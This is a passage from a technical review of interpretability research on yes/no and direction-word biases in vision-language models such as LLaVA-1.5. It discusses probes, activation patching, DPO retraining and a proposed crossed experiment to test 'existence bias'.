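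Removing the attention to system tokens without reallocating it left the yes rate on HallusionBench at 89.3%, so the system tokens don't seem to push the answer towards "yes". Moving all of that attention to the image lowered the rate to 65.8%, but moving it all to the text lowered the rate further, to 39.1%, so too little attention to the image can't be the whole problem.

The transfer to text produced the best accuracy on HallusionBench, 58.0%. A model that always answered "no" would get 57.8%.

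One example also suggests that the intervention can change the answer without changing how the model interprets the picture. The researchers showed LLaVA a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. It answered "yes" before the intervention and "no" after it, but in both explanations it described the topping as untypical.

These results provide little evidence for or against existence bias, because none of the benchmarks varies which objects are present while asking about a relation. They do count against a simple version in which the last layers take their "yes" directly from visual tokens that contain objects, since extra attention to the image should then have produced more "yes" answers. But information about the objects may reach the question's tokens well before layer 25, so the objects could still influence the answer that way.

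The effect also doesn't extend far beyond this model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which uses the same language model with better training data, gained on the same five benchmarks, but its accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the yes rate rose on three of the five benchmarks. On Qwen2-VL-7B, no accuracy score changed by more than 0.3 points. The researchers count the Qwen results as support because moving text attention to the image did more harm, but they give no evidence that system attention causes false "yes" answers in that model.

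### How one added word changes the answer

Ma and colleagues' work on direction words concerns a bias towards particular answers in questions that don't involve "yes". In the 55 cases they selected, adding a third direction word overturned a correct choice between two others, while adding an irrelevant word did far less harm.

Replacing the original wrong option with the attractive word kept the number of options at two but reduced accuracy from 100% to 16.3%, so the number of options isn't the cause. With the original two options, the models gave the correct one an average probability of 0.828, so they weren't close to undecided beforehand. With three options, that average was 0.297.

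To test whether the added word disrupted the models' use of the picture, Ma and colleagues compared attention maps from the final token. The maps for the correct and incorrect answers had an average correlation of 0.978 across the 55 cases, so the added word hardly changed where the models attended.

The researchers also trained linear probes to recover the true direction from the final token's hidden state. They trained the probes on cases the model got right and tested them on different scenes that it got wrong. The probes averaged 99.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for chance among four possible directions. Accuracy fell to 13.7% when a blank picture replaced the scene, so their accuracy on the real scenes didn't come from the prompt.

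That score is less informative than it looks. The probes already exceeded 92% at the first layer, where the model has had little opportunity to compare the two named objects. Each set of scenes contained the same two kinds of object, such as a sphere and a cube, so the probes could get the direction from the overall layout. The models also always answered the two-option question correctly, in both orders, which is better evidence that they could work out the relation. But the researchers selected only cases where this happened, so it doesn't show how often relation errors in general arise after the model has found the right relation.

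Activation patching located the point at which the answer changes. Copying the final token's state from the two-option run into the three-option run restored the correct answer, with the full effect about 60% of the way through the layers. Copying in the other direction made a correct answer wrong, starting at about 64%. In InternVL2-1B, setting the activations of 200 selected neurons to zero at the added word, out of roughly 4,900 in one part of layer 12, raised accuracy from zero to above 80%. The same kind of change had no effect once the information had moved to the final token.

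Finally, they retrained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method shows a model a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ to the same input $x$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for that answer, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the comparison, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as training raises the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's, measured against the same ratio in the original model.

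The training pictures showed only a torus and a pyramid in four arrangements. The data were balanced so that each direction word was the better answer equally often, as was each option letter. Training changed only small components added to the language model and left the image encoder and the connecting network unchanged.

In the 55 cases, accuracy with three options rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, and two-option accuracy stayed at 99.9%. In tests of all nine models on other pictures, an answer counted as correct only if it was right in every order of the options. With four options, this robust accuracy rose by up to 68.0 points on What'sUp and up to 20.1 points on VSR. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 6.4% to 56.0% on What'sUp. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers worked about as well in most models, but rewording the instructions in the prompt didn't fix the errors.

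The gains extended to "on" and "under", which the training never used. With four options, accuracy on those relations rose 7.0 points from 74.2%. Training on one pair of objects is very unlikely to have taught the models much about pictures in general, so it probably changed how they used information they already had.

The training may have changed more than the choice of words. The language model also connects positions in the picture to the objects' names, and retraining it can improve that step. LLaVA-1.5 in particular seems to have wrong information about position in many of its left/right errors, so the training may have corrected some of those too.

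The result is not evidence for or against existence bias, because both objects are present whether the model is right or wrong, and so their presence can't explain why an extra word changes the answer. But a model that chooses "behind" despite having information that the answer is "left" is similar to LLaVA giving a false "yes", in that the wrong answer can come from a preference for a word, with no contribution from the objects.

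### Repairing false agreement

Thube applied activation patching to the absurd statements from the MATS audit, most of which LLaVA had accepted. Each trial used two such statements about the same picture, one that the model correctly rejected and one that it wrongly accepted. Copying internal states from the first run into the second corrected about 23% of the errors over 420 trials. Patching attention components worked better than patching the other parts of each layer, and only a few attention heads had much effect.

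Thube places the strongest effects in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers". LLaVA-1.5 has no such separate layers to pass image information to the text, because it processes visual and text tokens in one sequence. In one figure, the most effective "later" layers are also given as 7 and 8, although the model has 32. The result therefore shows that some attention states can change the answer, but not that a separate link between text and image has failed.

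Another problem is that every repair turns a "TRUE" into a "FALSE", so a head that favours "FALSE" would count as a successful repair even if it contained no information about the picture. Controls with randomly chosen source runs would detect this only if those runs also ended in "FALSE".

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes a design that avoids this weakness. It uses questions such as "Is the dog above or below the table?" and pairs runs with opposite correct answers. The interventions try to restore each answer equally often, so a head that always favours "above" gains no advantage. Several heads in the language model still clearly influenced the answer, while single heads in the image encoder had weak, diffuse effects. The encoder as a whole could nevertheless play an important role, since it spreads information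 about layout over many tokens.

Thube blames the false agreement on training that rewards models for being agreeable. The patching results don't test this explanation, because they don't compare a model before and after such training. They don't test existence bias either, since they group absurd statements about missing objects with those about false relations.

### Training against plausible wrong answers

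*VaPR* offers more direct evidence that training can reduce yes bias. Its 30,000 training examples each contain a correct response and a wrong one that GPT-4o made by changing only the relevant detail. For one photograph, the correct response has a man standing next to a baby elephant in the water, and the wrong one has him far away near the water's edge. Both responses mention the same main objects and have similar wording and length, so recognising a man and an elephant isn't enough for the model to pick the correct one.

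The data also include yes/no questions with longer answers. Most such questions in LLaVA's original training data had "yes" as the correct answer, so the researchers used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions.

After DPO on these pairs, models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families answered "yes" less often on NaturalBench. Some, most clearly LLaVA-1.5-13B, began to answer "no" more often than "yes". The researchers attribute the change to better perception and reasoning, but the overshoot towards "no" suggests that the threshold for answering "yes" also rose.

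The gains in accuracy were small. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 12.7 to 14.5 on NaturalBench and from 62.1 to 62.9 on CV-Bench, but fell from 85.9 to 85.4 on POPE. The 13B model gained somewhat more on NaturalBench, going from 14.9 to 18.2.

Ordinary fine-tuning on only the correct responses lowered the 7B model's scores on all three tests, so training on as many "no" answers as "yes" answers was not enough to produce the improvement. Contrasting each correct response with a plausible wrong one seems to matter, although the researchers don't report how often the fine-tuned version answered "yes".

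The result is compatible with existence bias but doesn't favour it over a general lean towards "yes". *VaPR* trains a model to reject descriptions with the right objects in the wrong arrangement, which should weaken any tendency to accept objects as evidence for a relation. It also trains the model on more "no" answers, which should weaken a general lean towards "yes". Separate training runs, one with balanced yes/no questions about single objects and one with altered relations in open-ended answers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

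### Yes/no bias without pictures

Language models that receive no image also favour one answer over the other, but often it is "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of the same questions. One asked for "yes" or "no", and the other offered two statements with the same meanings. For each version they calculated

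$$\Delta = \text{accuracy when "no" is correct} - \text{accuracy when "yes" is correct}$$

and defined the bias as half the difference between the two versions:

$$\text{NBS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{choice}}\right)$$

A positive score means that asking for the words "yes" and "no" makes the model lean further towards "no". In an initial test of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, $\Delta$ was consistently higher in the yes/no version. The bias was strongest on questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Supplying that knowledge in the prompt or offering the option "I don't know" generally reduced the bias, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

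LLaVA's false "yes" could be the same kind of fallback, but with the opposite answer. The model would answer "yes" when it can't determine the relation, whatever the objects are. But this alone doesn't explain why it mostly answers "no" for blank pictures, which provide even less information.

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the answer word from its meaning in a task where models judged the sentiment of texts. The models classified 23.2% of the texts as positive when "yes" stood for positive sentiment, and 59.3% of the same texts as positive when "no" did. Most of this difference must therefore come from a preference for the word "no".

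Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", while others asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models gave more negative answers to the direct yes/no question than to the neutral prompt. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

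The published English counts support the first part of this claim but not the second. The table shows how often each model's answer amounted to choosing the first option ("valid" in the example).

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it valid?" | "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
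| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 43% |

In the last column, choosing "valid" means answering "no". A preference for the word "no" should therefore raise these figures above the neutral ones, yet they are lower for every model. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the neutral count for "void", when the matching count is the one for "valid". The counts look more like a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. The neutral prompt may also have inflated the count for whichever option it listed first.

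*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some text-only models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no" on the same kind of task.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows that even the same apparent lean can have different sources. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged moral dilemmas in prompts that reversed the question ("Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?") and the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. Let $d_{\text{yes first}}$ and $d_{\text{no first}}$ be the model's lean towards "yes" in the two orders, from −1 to 1. Then

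$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}\right), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}\right)$$

When "yes" was listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning leaned very strongly towards "no" (−0.91). A preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70, and a preference for the second option contributed −0.21.

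A third component appears only when neutral labels such as A and B replace "yes" and "no". GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extended reasoning, barely favoured either answer in the yes/no version (−0.08), but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever label stood for it. Huang found at least one such bias in every configuration tested, but its direction and source varied by model.

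These text-only results are not direct evidence for or against existence bias, but they make LLaVA's false-positive rate harder to interpret. Karthikeyan and colleagues always listed "yes" before "no" and never reversed the question, so their 96.5% could reflect a mix of preferences for the word "yes", the first option and the affirmative verdict, along with any effect of the objects themselves.

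## When a behaviour counts as evidence for a mechanism

Attributing LLaVA-1.5's errors to existence bias is a stronger claim than reporting its yes rate, because different processes can produce the same answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's behaviour as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Any such function fits a causal diagram with only two variables, an input and an output, so behaviour alone can't show what happens in between. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) gives the same warning about models that answer like people.

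Karthikeyan and colleagues say in their limitations that their findings are "only diagnostic and correlational". But in their conclusion they make causal claims, writing that "object presence rather than relational structure drives affirmative predictions" and that "existence bias dominates the final output".

Neither wording quite fits the evidence. Blanking the picture and removing shapes are interventions on the input, so they show more than a correlation, but they don't identify the internal signal responsible. The attention map, logit lens and probe results are correlational, so they can't show that existence bias "dominates".

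This kind of mismatch is common. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that none of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Many instead offered a good validation score, such as a large effect from disabling a component. Lin and Liu hand-picked the ten papers, but two human coders saw the same pattern in a sample of 30, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that most methods show that two things vary together or that changing one changes the other, but researchers often want to know why a model gave a particular answer, which takes further evidence.

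*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates what a model does, what its internal states encode, and whether it uses that encoded information. Most of the evidence in research on the cognitive abilities of language models is about behaviour, and little is about use. Researchers have developed several standards for closing the gap between evidence of behaviour and evidence of use, mostly on text models.

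### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on tasks such as judging film reviews. They reasoned that if attention explains an answer, the words with the most attention should also matter most by other measures, and shifting attention to other words should change the answer.

Attention didn't consistently match other measures of word importance, and changing the attention weights didn't consistently change the prediction. On one set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a standard measure of each word's importance was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but the researchers found weights that focused on "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the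 output by a median of only 0.006. If such different weights give practically the same prediction, one set of weights can't establish why the network made it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each review, without changing the part of the network that computes them. They showed that other weights could give the same answer, but not that a trained network would produce those weights. A second possible explanation also does not make the first one false.

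Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed other tests. They first trained networks with equal attention weights on every word. On a set of news articles, the $F_1$ score hardly changed (0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones), so attention could explain little there. They then trained networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, and used those weights to guide a simpler model. On three of four tasks, the simpler model did much worse with the new weights than with the original ones. On film reviews, it scored 0.700 with the new weights, 0.905 with the original ones and 0.863 with equal ones. The original weights must therefore have contained information about which words mattered.

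Attention can thus count as evidence only after testing whether the answer depends on it. For LLaVA, one could start by spreading the attention on the image evenly over all patches in the layers where it normally concentrates on the circle and the star. If the model still accepted nearly all false statements, attention to those objects in those layers couldn't be the cause.

### Control tasks for probes

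A probe can succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labelled words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

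| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real labels, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

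*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe can do well purely by memorising, and the task doesn't resemble language. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful.

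Newer controls target the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the correct answer. Earlier states in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

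LLaVA's probe reached 80.4%, but each question appears on both a black and a white background, so the likely shortcut is recognising a test question from its twin in the training data. To check for this, a control could assign a random "yes" or "no" to each combination of scene and question, use the same label for both backgrounds, and keep the original folds. The probe could then beat 50% only by recognising a question's twin. A control score of 75% would cast doubt on most of the original result, whereas a score near 50% would rule out this shortcut.

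### Removing information to test its use

Even a selective probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing it. They worked with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe with weights $W$ and applied a projection $P$ to each hidden state $h$ such that

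$$W P h = 0$$

This erases everything the probe relied on. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could do better than always naming the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT originally predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common class | Words correct after removal | After removing random directions |
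|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. The random control also matters, because removing detailed part-of-speech information meant removing 585 directions, and BERT lost well over a third of its correct predictions even when that many directions were removed at random.

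These figures are for words that BERT could see, and the result for phrases is different when the words are hidden, as they are in BERT's training. In that case, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for removing random directions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the model may still use the property even if its answer doesn't change.

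In a small test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mann and colleagues used a probe to find the five neurons that best predicted whether the model's answers were correct. Disabling any one of them had no effect on 200 questions. Disabling all five lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or four answers, while disabling five random neurons changed nothing. Neurons that predict an outcome very well may therefore contribute little to it.

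To test what causes existence bias, researchers could remove information about the relation and about the circle's presence from LLaVA in separate runs. If removing the relation didn't make true and false statements harder to tell apart, that would suggest LLaVA hadn't been using what the probe found. If removing the circle's presence lowered the score for "yes" more than removing random directions did, presence would be part of the cause.

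### Causal abstraction

Removing information from a network shows whether it matters, but not what role it plays. To test a proposed role, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write down an algorithm that might explain the network, match each of its intermediate results to a place in the network, and swap states between runs to see whether the network's behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts.

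Their example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that it first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the result at a certain place, and then adds $z$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) give 6. If the researchers replace the state at that place with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6), the answer should become

$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$$

The answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the place stored only $x$, and 15 if it stored the final total. The experiment can therefore show both what a state contains and whether it affects the answer. Cui and colleagues used the same logic with their three coloured squares.

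Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at almost every location tested, even after correction with a control task. Swapping states showed that only a few of these locations used the relation as the algorithm predicted. The match held for only some of the 1,000 examples, all of which BERT had answered correctly.

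Correct answers don't guarantee that a network's internal workings match a proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network with perfect accuracy that fails the swapping test for a proposed algorithm and alignment.

With this method, researchers choose how to match the network's states to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if this matching can be arbitrarily complicated, researchers can make almost any network fit almost any algorithm. A convincing test therefore needs a simple matching rule, preferably one they fix before seeing the results.

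### Rival explanations for a false "yes"

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common failure in which several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. At least six explanations fit LLaVA's high false-positive rate. The table shows what each predicts when the circle is below the star and the question is "Is the circle above the star?"

| Explanation | A blue square replaces the circle | Another shape is added | "Is it wrong to say the circle is above the star?" | "Is the circle above or below the star?" |
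|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named objects count as evidence | "Yes" less likely | No change | "No" | Can beat chance |
| Any objects count as evidence | No change | "Yes" more likely | "No" | Can beat chance |
| Low criterion for "yes" | "Yes" may be less likely | No change | "Yes" | Can beat chance |
| Agreement with the user's statement | "Yes" may be less likely | No change | "Yes" | Can beat chance |
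| Preference for the word "yes" | "Yes" may be less likely | No change | "Yes" | Can beat chance |
| Relation lost before the decision | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | About 50% |

Replacing the circle can make "yes" less likely even without existence bias, because a missing circle may count against the statement more than a misplaced one.

In the negated question, "yes" is also the correct answer when the circle is below the star. Researchers therefore need to ask the negated question about true relations too, where a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce errors.

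A low criterion, a tendency to agree with the user and a preference for the word "yes" all lead to the same predictions in the table, but two changes to the prompt can distinguish them. If the model answers "A" for "it is above" and "B" for "it isn't", a preference for the word "yes" has no effect, but the other two still affect the answer. If the user first says, "I think the circle is below the star", a tendency to agree should make "yes" less likely, while the effects of the other two should not change.

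Losing the relation wouldn't by itself make a model favour "yes" over "no", so this explanation has to be combined with one of the others. LLaVA's score on direction questions also rules out a complete loss.

### A crossed experiment

Several of these causes may act together, so an experiment should estimate how much each contributes. A simple model of the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" is

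$$z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = b + \beta_R R + \beta_N N + \beta_U U$$

where $R$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of named objects in the picture, and $U$ is the number of unnamed ones. If only the named objects count, $\beta_N$ is positive and $\beta_U$ is zero. If any objects count equally, the two are the same. A low criterion, agreement and a preference for "yes" all raise $b$, and losing the relation makes $\beta_R$ zero.

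To estimate these numbers, researchers could draw scenes of coloured shapes that vary four things independently:

- **Layout:** the circle's place is above or below the star's.
- **Subject:** the circle is present or absent.
- **Reference object:** the star is present or absent.
- **Unnamed objects:** there are none, one, two or three.

This gives 32 combinations, or 28 after removing four duplicates, because the layout makes no difference when both named objects are missing. With 200 scenes for each, the standard error of a 50% yes rate would be about 3.5 percentage points.

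The layout still matters when one named object is missing. A star at the bottom of the picture might suggest that the circle is above it, even if there is no circle. The correct answer is "no" whether the star is at the top or the bottom, so any difference in a model's answers between the two layouts would reveal this kind of guessing.

Crossing the factors also separates the identity of the shapes from their number, which the object-removal test on LLaVA didn't do. A picture with two shapes can contain both named objects, one of them, or neither.

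Each scene would come with the direct question, the negated question and a choice between two directions, which has a correct answer only when both named objects are present. Researchers should also check that the model can handle the negation, for instance by asking "Is it wrong to say that there is a star?" If the model ignores the word "wrong", the negated questions can't distinguish between the explanations.

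### Two cells with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented to show how the predictions differ. Each picture contains two shapes, and the statement is "The circle is above the star". In the first picture, the circle is below the star. In the second, a blue square replaces the circle.

Suppose that under either version of existence bias, the score difference is −2 for an empty picture and each shape that counts adds 2. With both named objects present, the total is −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, which gives an 88% probability of "yes". Replacing the circle with a square lowers the total to 0, or 50%, if only the named objects count, but leaves it at 2 if any object counts.

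Now suppose the model instead has a low criterion, which adds a constant 3 to the score for "yes". A misplaced circle lowers that score by 1 and a missing circle lowers it by 3. The totals are 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 − 3 = 0, the same as when only the named objects count.

The negated question separates these two explanations. Evidence for the statement becomes evidence against "yes", so the totals under existence bias change sign. Under a low criterion, the constant 3 still favours "yes" and only the evidence changes sign, so the totals become 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6.

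| Explanation | Circle below star, direct | Square instead of circle, direct | Circle below star, negated | Square instead of circle, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named objects count | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Any objects count | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Low criterion | 88% | 50% | 98% | over 99% |

The direct question about the first picture, which is the only kind in a balanced test, gives 88% in every row.

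### Patching presence while the relation stays the same

The crossed experiment changes the picture, so it can't show which internal signal produces the effect. Removing the circle changes both the signal for the circle's presence and the relation. To identify the signal responsible, researchers would need to change the presence signal without changing the relation.

One solution is to vary how clearly the circle is visible. Two pictures could show the circle in the same place below the star, in strong pink in one and pale pink in the other. Cui and colleagues also build pairs of inputs with exactly one difference. Researchers would ask LLaVA the same question about both pictures, then copy the hidden state at the word "circle" from the run with the strong pink circle into the run with the pale one. They should use only pairs in which LLaVA reports a circle in both pictures, so that the pale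 circle doesn't count as missing.

In "Is the pink circle above the green star?", the word "circle" comes before "above", so the hidden state at "circle" can't contain the answer to the question. Copying that state therefore can't simply transfer an already computed "yes".

If presence counts as evidence, the score for "yes" should rise whether the statement is true or false. A model that relies on the relation should instead become more confident in the correct answer, because a clearer circle also has a clearer position. A fixed preference for "yes" predicts no change. If $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_F$ are the changes for true and false statements, the two effects are

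$$\text{presence} = \frac{\Delta_T + \Delta_F}{2}, \qquad \text{relation} = \frac{\Delta_T - \Delta_F}{2}$$

If the changes were 1.5 and 0.5 (made-up numbers), presence would contribute 1.0 and the relation 0.5. Copying random changes of the same size would show how much of this comes from disturbing the model. Researchers could test whether objects the question doesn't name also count by varying the colour of an extra square and copying the visual tokens that cover it.

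Lin and Liu ask researchers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. The formula above assumes that a clearer position helps true and false statements equally. Researchers could test this by comparing how much the stronger colour improves the choice between "above" and "below" for each layout. If it helped much more when the circle was above the star, the average would mix the effect of presence with the effect of the relation. A higher score for "yes" on false statements would then be better evidence for existence bias, because a clearer view of the circle below the star should lower that score.
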